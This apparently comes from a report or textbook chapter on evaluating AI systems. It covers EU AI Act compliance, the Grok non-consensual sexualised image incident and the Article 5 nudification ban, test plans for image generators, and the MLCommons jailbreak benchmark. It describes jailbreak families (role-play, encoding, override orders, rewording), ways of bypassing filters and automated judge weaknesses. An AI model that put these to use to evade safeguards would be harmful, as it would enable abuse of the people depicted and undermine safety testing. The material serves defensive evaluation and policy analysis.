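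The route also determines who decides whether a change needs a new assessment. Under internal control, the provider decides whether its own change is substantial. With a notified body, the provider must report any intended change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether it needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under either route, Article 20 requires the provider to take immediate corrective action on a known breach, which could mean switching off automatic scoring until the new version is ready.

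The rule for older systems could discourage repairs. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. The provider of an old CV tool might avoid adding a filter for fear of losing the exemption. Regulators could remove that fear by stating that a narrow protective filter is not a significant design change.

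### Self-assessment or an outside examiner

The legislators limited third-party assessment mainly because they doubted that certifiers had the expertise to assess AI. Recital 125 cites certifiers' existing experience in product safety and the different risks of AI, and makes self-assessment the general rule for systems outside regulated products, at least at first. The concern is fair, since someone who can audit a factory's records may not know how to attack a language model or observe recruiters under time pressure. The provider has the engineers, the logs and the complaints. The amended Act addresses part of the problem with codes that specify which technologies a notified body may assess. One code is for generative AI and another covers AI agents, but none is for recruitment tools.

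Self-assessment is also cheaper and faster, especially for later changes. Suppose an outside review of each filter change costs €8,000 and takes six weeks. A provider that makes ten changes a year would pay €80,000. If an attack pushes 30 honest applicants a week off shortlists, 180 would lose their places during one review. An internal team might approve the same change in two days.

The strongest argument for third-party assessment is independence. Under internal control, the CV tool's provider sets its own risk limits and judges whether it has met them, and it earns nothing from the tool until it passes. Even honest staff may stop looking for problems once they have a result that allows a launch. A notified body faces less of this pressure, but still some, because the provider usually chooses it and pays its fees. The amended Act handles this better for systems under the AI Office that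 need third-party assessment, because the Commission is responsible for the assessment and entrusts the work to a notified body, although the provider still pays.

For a system such as the CV tool, the best use of an outsider would be to examine the misuse scenarios, the thresholds and the plan for future changes before release. The provider could then install filters within the plan without waiting, and the outsider would audit a sample each year. Suppose the provider makes 40 changes in a year and wrongly treats four of them as minor. An auditor who picks ten at random has about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four:

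1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.70

Article 43 does not require notified bodies to assess recruitment tools. The Commission can extend this requirement to more Annex III areas, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. To judge how well internal control works, it will need to see misuse evidence that providers currently have no general duty to publish.

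## Grok's sexualised images and the EU ban that followed

The AI Act does not normally class a public image generator as high-risk, so the generator's provider need not follow Article 9 or complete a conformity assessment. In early January 2026, people used image tools of this kind in Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make millions of sexualised pictures, many from photographs of real people. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned image generators that foreseeably produce intimate images of people without their consent and lack adequate safeguards against doing so.

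### Sixteen days from launch to block

xAI owns the social network X, where Grok has a public account that answers users' posts. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X gave users a feature that could alter photographs of real people. A user could ask the account to change a picture, and Grok would publish the result for anyone to see.

*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), dates the surge in use to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. Users asked it to remove the clothes of women and children, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Some of the women were actresses or influencers, and others were ordinary X users.

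Outsiders noticed at once. On 31 December the AI detection company Copyleaks counted roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it was watching, Indicator reported. X acted eight days later, and then in stages:

- On 8 January (9 January in some accounts), X limited image creation on Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still undress people. Grok's website also went on producing graphic sexual images for free, according to Futurism (2026).
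- On 14 January, X stopped the account from putting real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers too. It also promised that Grok would not generate such images in places where they are illegal, as *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports.

The paywall reduced the number of people who could misuse the feature but didn't make misuse any harder for those who paid. The later block addressed the misuse itself, but only on X. About a week afterwards, Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Grok's app and website still let users make sexual content in private. If xAI had written the misuse case as "a user obtains a sexualised image of a real person who has not agreed to it", its engineers would have had to test the app and website as well, because they lead to the same result. In June,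 *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) reported that Grok still hosted and generated sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

X said users were responsible. A spokesperson told reporters that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to TechSpot (2026). Tesla made a similar argument about inattentive drivers, and X's has the same weakness. Suspending an account punishes one user after the picture is public but doesn't stop others from making the same request.

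### How many images, and of what

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced from 29 December. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 images (65%) as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. CCDH then scaled these counts up to the total:

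12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

Sampling error hardly affects the larger figure, which has a 95% margin of error of about 30,000 images either way. The figure for children depends on only 101 images, so its range, roughly 19,000 to 28,000, is proportionally much wider. Misclassification could matter more than sampling error. If the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other images and nobody checked, about 20 of the 101 would be mistakes.

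CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It did not assess whether the people in the images had consented. Musk's bikini picture, which he shared himself, would have counted if it had been in the sample. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written summary in an incident database, calls all 3 million images non-consensual, which the estimate cannot support.

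The New York Times made a lower estimate, that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images, or 41%, were sexualised images of women. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and another to judge whether the image was sexual, and people checked a selection by hand. Much of the gap with CCDH's figure exists because CCDH included men and children and used a broad definition.

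AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) provides a rough check on the newspaper's 41% figure. Of more than 20,000 images, 53% contained people in minimal clothing, and 81% of these appeared to be women. Multiplying the two gives about 43%. The volume of sexualised images is therefore well supported, but the number made without consent remains unknown.

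### What xAI could have known before launch

xAI had good reason to expect this misuse. Apps for undressing women in photographs first appeared around 2019, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, and governments had been trying to restrict them ever since. One forum for fake sexual videos held 43,000 of them, depicting 3,800 people, at its peak in 2023. By the Johner Institute's standard, under which one occurrence makes a misuse foreseeable, the question was settled years before Grok's feature existed.

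xAI also knew that some of its own users wanted sexual content, because it had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for that purpose in August 2025, TechSpot reported. This is weaker evidence, since a person who wants erotic pictures of invented people may have no wish to undress a colleague. Competitors' products are more telling. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief from the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, observe that most large general-purpose systems already had safeguards against non-consensual sexual images. Other developers had evidently foreseen the problem.

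The definition of foreseeable misuse depends on predictable behaviour, so an evaluator could have found the fault without forecasting 4.4 million images in nine days or a craze started by the company's owner, which perhaps nobody could have predicted. A member of staff could have uploaded their own photograph, asked Grok to undress them and seen whether it complied. The design also contributed to the scale. Older tools required people to find an obscure website, whereas Grok took requests on a large social network and published its answers there, so every image also advertised the feature.

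### What Article 5 now prohibits

Lawmakers were already revising the AI Act when the scandal broke, and they used the revision to add two prohibitions to Article 5, the Act's list of banned practices. The prohibitions appear in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their consent. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. It must also be for that particular generation or manipulation, so posting a holiday photograph does not count as consent.

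Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as an existing EU directive defines it. The point contains no exception for consent and does not require an identifiable child. According to the preamble, it also covers wholly synthetic material.

Read alone, these points could outlaw nearly any capable image generator, because almost any of them might produce such a picture once. Paragraph 1a therefore limits the ban on supplying a system to two situations:

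- Generating the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose.
- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or functions make that material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. These must reliably prevent the outcome, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct misuse that people observe or report.

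An app that advertises undressing falls into the first category. Grok's maker could say that the editing feature was for harmless fun, so a case like Grok's would depend on the second. There, an authority has to show both that the bad outcome was foreseeable and that a filter was missing. A system that cannot produce the material does not break the law just because it lacks a filter.

Misuse matters far more under paragraph 1a than under Article 9. Any image generator can be illegal to sell if its provider fails to address foreseeable misuse, whatever purpose the instructions state.

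The rule for users is narrower. It covers only deployers who use the system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, so an accidental result is not a breach. Since the Act defines deployers as professional users, a teenager at home who digitally undresses a classmate in a photo probably falls outside this rule, and criminal law has to deal with that case.

Many of the images from January would also fall outside the ban. Recital 12, in the preamble, lists the intimate parts, notably the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. It excludes realistic pictures of partial nudity that reveal none of these and show no sexually explicit activity. Point (ba) therefore usually doesn't cover an ordinary bikini picture, even if a stranger made it to humiliate the woman in it, though privacy or harassment laws may still apply. CCDH's figure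 of 3 million includes images of people in swimwear and underwear, so it is not a count of images that the EU has now banned.

### How good the safeguards must be

Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards: data cleaning, refusal training, safe prompt design, controls on outputs, filters, usage restrictions, abuse detection, and procedures for acting on complaints. It does not require all of them. Euronews reported that the AI Office will look at whether safeguards are part of the model's core architecture, but several of the recital's examples work outside the model.

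The safeguards must be reasonable for the specific system. According to the recital, they are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material. The assessment must include known and foreseeable misuse, and foreseeable ways to bypass the safeguards without significant technical modification.

The requirement for a demonstrable effect is the more useful half of this standard. If every developer relied on a blocklist of words, a provider could match the state of the art with a filter that is easy to evade. The provider would still have to show that the filter worked, which requires a test, even though the provision doesn't use the word "test".

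The recital is also more lenient than the article, which requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the outcome. A filter that cuts successful requests from 40% to 4% greatly reduces the likelihood of that outcome, but few people would call it reliable prevention. Only the article is binding, so a cautious provider would aim for reliability and use the recital to argue that an occasional failure is not a breach.

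When people get round a safeguard, the provider has a separate duty to take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system. The X paywall would be a poor corrective measure, since paying users could still repeat the reported misuse. Providers that keep control of their system, for example by offering it through a website, may also need ways to monitor and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law.

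### An evaluation plan for an image generator

A provider can turn paragraph 1a into a test plan by asking what evidence would support or refute each part of it.

| Part of the legal test | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|
| Functions open to users | Results for every route to the model, such as a social media account, an app, a website and a connection for other companies' software |
| Foreseeable outcome | A list of misuse cases from complaints, news reports and competitors' incidents |
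| Reproducible outcome | Repeated attempts with different photographs, and the share that succeed |
| No significant technical modification | Attempts with reworded requests, other languages and small changes to the photograph |
| Reliable prevention | Attack success rate against a threshold set in advance, with false refusals |
| Correction of misuse | Time from a report to a working fix on every route, and a regression test for later versions |

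The standing requirement might read: "No version may produce a realistic image of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, unless the system holds that person's recorded consent." It applies to the image produced, so naming a different garment or rewording the request does not get around it. A provider that also wants to prevent degrading bikini pictures can add a stricter rule.

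For photographs, testers can recruit adults who agree in writing to the specific test, including how any images will be stored and deleted. If an attack then succeeds, the system fails the test but no one is abused. Testers can supplement the volunteers with invented faces, but a system may treat famous people differently, and they are unlikely to volunteer. Testers can check a famous person's name and face with the image generator disconnected, recording only whether the filters would have stopped the request.

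Suppose the provider runs 600 forbidden requests and none succeeds. If the test resembles real use, the true success rate is below 0.5% with about 95% confidence. That may be enough for a small service. But the New York Times estimate implies that Grok posted an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. If users sent 200,000 forbidden requests a day, a success rate of 0.5% would still produce 1,000 images. The provider would need about 60,000 attempts without a failure to show that the number was below ten a day:

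3 / 60,000 × 200,000 = 10

No team could judge that many results by eye, so the provider would have to automate most of the judging and have people check a sample. It could also rely less on a single success rate by suspending accounts after repeated attempts, because someone with three tries can do less harm than someone with 300.

A second set of requests measures false refusals. Recital 12 leaves room for several uses that would make suitable examples: virtual clothes-fitting, medical images, artistic nudes that do not realistically depict identifiable people, and simple edits such as a brighter background. Some legitimate requests are identical to abusive ones. "Show me without this shirt" could come from the person in the photograph or from someone who copied it, and no filter can distinguish the two. The provider must either refuse both or build a way to verify consent.

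A team can test how quickly it corrects faults by running a drill, in which a staff member files an ordinary complaint about a planted fault and the team measures how long it takes to fix it on every route. X took eight days from the start of the surge to introduce its paywall and 14 to block the edits on its own network. Grok produced an average of about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day over the nine days, so a target in hours would be more appropriate for a service of that size.

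### Testing for child abuse material

Consent cannot make a test lawful where children are concerned, but point (bb) makes an exception where a "without right" defence applies under national law, meaning the law recognises a legitimate reason for the activity. Recital 13 says this includes red teaming and evaluation to check that a system complies with the ban. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from INHOPE, the international association of reporting hotlines, describes the defence as limited and refers to "authorised testing".

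The recital does not itself authorise anyone. A company needs a defence under the law of the country where it works, and without one, good intentions may not be enough. Its lawyers should establish whether it has a defence before a red team starts, and freelance testers should never assume that the company's permission protects them.

Engineers can do much of the evaluation without producing illegal material. They can check that the training data was screened, and measure on harmless photographs how well a classifier distinguishes children from adults. They can also disconnect the generator and test whether filters reject requests for such material. Teenagers need particular attention, because a classifier that is usually right about small children may be much less accurate for people close to 18.

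Even if each filter passes these tests alone, the complete system may still fail, and the model may be able to produce material that nobody has lawfully checked for. Where national law permits, an authorised body could test the complete system under strict controls and give the provider only the failure rates. Otherwise, the provider should assume that the model can produce such material and choose stronger safeguards, such as refusing every sexual request that involves a person who might be under 18.

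### Vague terms and disputed consent

One lawmaker quoted by the European Parliament called the law "an outright ban on AI nudification apps", while Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares that it "is not a strict prohibition". Each description is partly right, because the law bans tools intended for abuse outright but bans general tools only under certain conditions.

The conditional part depends on words such as "reasonable", "adequate" and "reproducible", without setting numerical thresholds. A provider whose filter fails once in 2,000 attempts cannot tell from the text whether its system may stay on the market. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Parliament's position in March exempted systems with "effective safety measures". That wording was simpler but no more precise.

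A general standard is defensible because a fixed success rate would suit neither a small design tool nor a social network, and any compulsory list of filters would soon be out of date. It also lets regulators expect more as safeguards improve. But fines of this size call for more guidance than the text gives. Around the time the prohibition took effect, the European Commission published draft guidelines on how the bans apply, with comments open until 8 January 2027. Providers therefore have to comply before they know the Commission's final interpretation.

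Belén Luna Sanz, an advocate for women's and digital rights, told Soares that the ban's requirement for an identifiable person makes protection harder to obtain. The requirement covers more than faces, because a name, a location or an online identifier can also identify someone. The researcher Silvia Semenzin raised the example of AI images that show Muslim women without hijabs, which some of these women may experience as a serious violation. The ban does not cover those images, and a wider definition would be hard to test because what counts as intimate would depend on each person's beliefs.

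Semenzin also wants anyone who creates or shares an image to have to prove consent, so that victims do not have to prove they never gave it. Recital 12 partly meets this demand, since systems intended to make such material should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. A general image generator that does not collect consent cannot show whether it was given, which is a strong reason for it to refuse to make such material.

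### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are harder to regulate because anyone can download and alter them. Before lawmakers agreed the final text, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann supported the ban but warned that it could burden open-source developers. They argued that providers should not be liable for every jailbreak, because no provider can rule out someone getting round its safeguards. In their view, a third party that removes the safeguards and builds its own application should be responsible.

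The final text reflects much of this. It requires reasonable safeguards, excludes outcomes that need significant technical modification, and varies the duty to correct according to how a provider releases its system. The preamble also says that the ban should not stop providers from developing their systems' technical capabilities.

Deciding which modifications are significant is difficult. Retraining a model on thousands of images probably qualifies. But some open models come with a separate safety filter that a user can disable by changing a line of code. If that counts as significant, a provider can comply by adding a filter that hardly protects anyone. Otherwise, the provider needs to build safeguards into the model, such as by excluding sexual images from its training data. These safeguards also make the model worse at some legitimate tasks. The better reading is that a change is not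 significant if an ordinary user can make it by following short instructions, because it is easy to foresee.

Open models are also harder to correct after release. xAI could change Grok for every user at once. The developer of an open model can publish a repaired version and stop distributing the old one, but it can't recall the copies on other people's computers. Testing before release therefore matters more, and it should cover the easy modifications that users are likely to try.

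### Who enforces the ban

According to TechSpot, France, the UK, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil were investigating Grok's images in January. Conger and colleagues also reported an investigation in the United States. The EU's new prohibition does not apply retroactively to those events. The European Commission's announcement of 2 December 2026, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, reports no finding against X or xAI. It says the Commission used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to request information from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how they keep undressing apps off their services.

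National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement of the ban. Soares reported that only eight member states had designated a market surveillance authority by June, and that even those authorities had limited powers until their parliaments passed national laws. Berdaï said her office had the skills to act but not the legal authority. Lithuania's regulator did not yet know how the work would be divided.

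The lack of national authorities matters less for a system like Grok, because the AI Office alone supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the Commission has the same powers over AI in very large online platforms. The gap is a bigger problem for small undressing apps whose makers use somebody else's model. The ban forbids these apps most clearly. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, describes one such service that requires only an email address and gives users their first images free.

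The European Commission says that individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves to enforce the bans. But the Commission's online complaint tool covers only systems within the AI Office's remit, and a victim who sues must first find out who runs the app.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that for small and medium-sized companies the maximum is the lower of the two. A company with an undressing app and a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €140,000. Removing the app from app stores and search results may hurt the company more than the fine, so the Commission's requests to Apple and Google are a sensible first step.

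One lawmaker, Markéta Gregorová, expects the cost to most providers to be minimal because they already have such protections. That is probably true of the major developers, though Grok was still producing sexualised deepfakes when she said it. Many makers of apps dedicated to producing such images have no safeguards, and some will change their name or move to another country.

The UK has chosen criminal law for such tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), guidance for police from October 2026, covers new offences in sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. They apply to people who make or supply the tools, so police can act against suppliers as well as users. According to INHOPE, EU negotiators provisionally agreed in June 2026 to extend EU criminal law, too, to AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce child abuse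 material, but the agreement still needs formal adoption. Criminal law suits suppliers who intend the abuse. The AI Act's test of safeguards is more useful when the provider of a general image generator has neglected a predictable misuse, because it gives the provider something to fix.

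## The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark: a collection of attacks used as a test

A company that tests its own product can choose its own attacks, so its results are hard to compare with anyone else's. A benchmark gives different systems the same test under the same conditions. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and universities that grew out of a project to benchmark computing speed, has developed one for jailbreaks. It published the method in February 2026 as version 0.7 and the first results for named systems in October 2026 as version 1.0.

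### Incompatible lists of harmful requests

Researchers already had collections of harmful requests that a model ought to refuse. The three most widely used are AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. De Sá, de Senna and colleagues found in *UnifiedBench* that their categories do not match. AdvBench's 520 requests have no categories, HarmBench uses seven subjects, including a catch-all called "General Harm", and JailbreakBench uses ten that follow OpenAI's usage policies. A developer whose model does badly in one HarmBench category therefore cannot easily check the result against the other two collections.

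De Sá and colleagues merged AdvBench's 520 requests with 200 from HarmBench and the 80 from JailbreakBench that were not duplicates, and sorted them into seven new categories. They wrote ten more requests, for a total of 810, because the existing sets had too few examples of a chatbot breaking its operator's rules, such as a shop's assistant discussing competitors.

The merger required some debatable choices. Sexual content and general illegal activity share a category, on the grounds that a model should refuse both for legal or social reasons, but the maker of a children's app would probably want separate figures. The new categories also describe only the harm requested, not how an attacker might disguise the request, which a developer needs to know to repair a safeguard.

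The problem extends beyond these three collections. *SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, reviewed 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024 and found that developers used only a small fraction of them, and that practice varied widely. English was the only language in 113 of the datasets, and few contained natural conversations between users and models. Of the 59 datasets published in 2024, 34 took some or all of their entries from older ones, so two tests may agree simply because they share questions.

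### Sorting attacks by how they work

MLCommons' earlier version 0.5 showed how much a score depends on which attacks are included. *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 39 unnamed text systems on 1,200 requests in plain and disguised form. The average share of safe answers fell from 79.9% for plain requests to 60.1% for disguised ones. Two of the attack methods reduced the share of safe answers greatly, and one barely changed it. Since every method counted equally, adding more weak attacks would have improved the scores without making any system safer.

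Version 0.7 is an attempt to make that choice less arbitrary. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, set six requirements for classifying attacks:

- The benchmark covers only attacks that fit in a single prompt.
- Categories describe how an attack works, not the harm it seeks.
- Each prompt belongs to exactly one category.
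- Each division into subcategories follows a single rule.
- Every category has examples that testers can run.
- The categories cover all the main ways of getting round safeguards.

The resulting scheme has four families of attacks, divided into eight categories and 17 types. The first family changes the wording or spelling of a request but keeps its meaning. The second hides the request in a code or an unusual format. The third openly tells the model to ignore its rules or play a character who has none. The fourth depends on how the attacker arranges or frames the parts of the prompt.

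Someone can use the same role-play to ask for help with fraud or with a weapon, so the method of attack is separate from the harm. A developer that learns only that its model fails on fraud may add training on fraud and leave the role-play working for everything else. A result for role-play across all subjects shows the developer the weakness it needs to fix.

Sampling attack categories evenly and reporting results for each category keep the mix of attacks from determining the result. Suppose a system fails on 2% of role-play prompts and 40% of encoded ones. In a test with 900 role-play prompts and 100 encoded ones, it would fail 58 times in 1,000, or 5.8%. With 500 of each, the same system would fail 210 times, or 21%. The failure rates for each category would be 2% and 40% in both tests.

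The rule of one category per prompt prevents double counting, but it also means that version 0.7 leaves out prompts that combine several techniques if none clearly dominates, even though attackers have good reason to combine them. Version 0.7 also leaves out attacks that develop over a conversation and instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs, such as the email attack on the office assistant.

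Maple and colleagues published no test results with version 0.7. They had found that the automated judge's accuracy varied with the type of attack, so an apparent weakness in a model might have been a weakness in the judge.

### The test in version 1.0

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report the first complete run in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They chose popular open-weight models by counting recent downloads, with at most one model per company in each of two size classes. Two of the ten selected models became unavailable. The remaining smaller models were Google's Gemma 3N E4B, Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The larger ones were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Google's Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7.

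MLCommons left out closed commercial systems for now, partly because it could not control what their operators did with the test prompts and because their terms of service may forbid attacks. Some contributors to the benchmark work for Google DeepMind, and two of the tested models are Google's, so a selection rule that anyone can check is a sensible precaution against favouritism.

The test began with 264 plain harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. To choose them, MLCommons ran about 12,000 public prompts on 12 systems and kept those that at least two systems answered unsafely but most handled safely. A request that every model answers can't show whether a jailbreak works, because there is no refusal to overcome. Two people then selected requests that were short, clear and easy to disguise.

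The testers gave each system the requests in both plain and disguised form. The benchmark used 12 attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, but the results exclude one because of a problem with the judge. The resilience gap is the difference between the share of plain requests a system answers safely and the share of disguised ones. If a system answers 95% of plain requests safely and 80% of disguised ones, its gap is 15 percentage points.

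### How the judge marks an answer

Version 1.0 scores each answer from 0 to 2 on two scales. "Legitimization" measures whether the answer treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and "enablement" measures whether it helps someone carry it out. The scales are separate because an answer to a harmful request may open with a refusal and then give instructions, or agree to help and say nothing useful. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe. An answer that condemns burglary but explains how to defeat a particular lock would be unsafe because it would score 0 for legitimization but 2 for enablement.

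A group of language models scores the answers, after decoding any that are encoded. To check these judges, MLCommons collected 859 answers with human labels. Nine people independently labelled 40 of them and agreed well on the final verdict (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but less well on the two component scores (0.54 and 0.63). A single person labelled the rest, so one reviewer's habits could affect most of the labels used to check the judges.

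The automated judge passed 16.4% of the answers that humans had labelled unsafe and flagged 37.9% of those they had labelled safe. MLCommons tuned it to miss few unsafe answers, which tends to increase false alarms. But the judge in version 0.5 had error rates of 17.1% and 29.7%, and Goel and colleagues had written that its accuracy was lower than they would accept for version 1.0. The two sets of labelled answers differ, so the figures do not prove that the judge got worse, but they also do not show that it reached the required standard.

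The published error rates cannot be used to correct the benchmark's results either. If the judge had flagged 37.9% of safe answers throughout the benchmark, even perfectly safe systems would have appeared to fail 37.9% of the time, but the measured failure rate under attack was only 18.65%. The judge's false-alarm rate must therefore have been far lower in the benchmark than on the labelled answers, perhaps because the benchmark contains more plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. The published figures are not enough to work out what that rate was.

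### Results for eight systems

Across all eight systems, the share of answers judged unsafe rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. The hazards differed widely:

| Hazard | Unsafe, plain request | Unsafe, under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
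| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |

Models refused plain requests about violence and weapons most reliably, but lost most of that advantage under attack. This is the benchmark's most useful finding for someone choosing a model, because a good record on plain requests is weak evidence of resistance to disguised ones. The figures for plain requests are rough, however, because 24 requests to each of eight systems gave only 192 answers per hazard, so 1.56% is three answers.

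Role-play and templates were the most successful category of attack, with 35.7% of answers judged unsafe. Attacks that put the request inside a structured format reached 32.8%. Encoding tricks, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes of wording all fell between 12.0% and 14.9%. Some of the weaker attacks may have failed because the model couldn't decode the request, in which case a more capable model might give more unsafe answers.

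The three smaller systems had an average gap of about 21 points. Since the average for all eight was 7.57, the five larger ones barely changed on average. Gemma 4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have recognised the attacks or misunderstood the disguised requests, or the judge may have failed to understand their answers. Maple and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

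A model can also resist attacks by refusing anything that looks like one, including a harmless story written as role-play. JailbreakBench pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, so testers can count false refusals. Version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark reports no such count, so an overcautious system may score better than it should. MLCommons may later test separately for refusals triggered by an attack's style.

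The overall gap is much smaller than the 19.8 points in version 0.5, but the systems, requests, attacks and judge all changed between versions, so the smaller gap doesn't show that models have become safer.

### What a clean result supports

Suppose a system passes every one of *n* trials. If each trial has the same probability *p* of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

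(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*pn*), and since ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million attempts. One failure in those 1,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

An imperfect judge weakens the evidence further. If it misses 16.4% of unsafe answers, it flags 83.6% of them, and 1,000 trials without a flag are compatible with a failure rate of about 0.36% (0.003 / 0.836).

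A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high risk from one persistent person. A 1% chance per attempt becomes about 63% over 100 independent attempts. A 0.3% chance, which 1,000 trials without a successful attack cannot rule out, becomes about 26%. An attacker who can make 1,000 attempts, as the testers did, might therefore have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

These calculations also show that testing becomes impractical when failures are very rare. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million attempts, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that if the true rate is too low for any practical test to detect, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and require other kinds of evidence. This limit matters most for misuse that could kill many people, because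 even a very low rate may be unacceptable.

The failure rate also depends on how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gave each model 90 prompts, 100 times each, and used three definitions of failure. The narrowest counted only harmful answers, the second also counted answers that failed to refuse, and the third also counted gibberish. Gemma, one of the models tested, failed to refuse in 14.14% of its answers but produced almost no gibberish. Predicting the number of incidents from a failure rate first requires deciding whether an answer that neither refuses nor helps counts as an incident.

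### Why attackers break the assumptions

The formula treats every trial as independent, with the same chance of failure, but test prompts are often variations on a few requests. Suppose a developer writes 50 requests and disguises each in 20 ways, making 1,000 prompts. If a model that refuses one version usually refuses the others, the evidence is closer to 50 trials than to 1,000, and the upper bound is closer to 6% than to 0.3%. Version 1.0 also reuses its 264 requests across attacks.

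Repeating a prompt is useful because a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time, though it doesn't show how the model handles other prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) repeated each prompt 100 times. About 5.5% of answers were failures even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to make answers least random, so three safe answers to the same prompt are weak evidence that the model will always handle it safely.

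Companies' own reports often combine prompts and repetitions in ways that do not fit the formula. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in such reports. Anthropic counted tasks with up to 30 attempts each, while Google allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on the task in its Gemini report. Ten unsolved tasks with 30 attempts each are not 300 independent trials. A reported 0% without the number of trials is even less informative, because it may be rounded.

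A real attacker also learns from each refusal. If one disguise fails, the attacker can vary it using what the model's answer revealed, so the chance of success may rise with every attempt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attacks get past published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection when they are adapted to the particular defence. A fixed list cannot reproduce this because every prompt was written before the system gave any answers.

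One kind of attack has many settings, such as the length of the prompt or the number of examples in it. Version 1.0 chose the settings that had worked best against three models. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026), co-written by the lead researcher of version 1.0, reports that in both families of attack it examined, other settings succeeded on prompts that the best one missed. A developer who blocks only the reported setting may therefore leave the others working.

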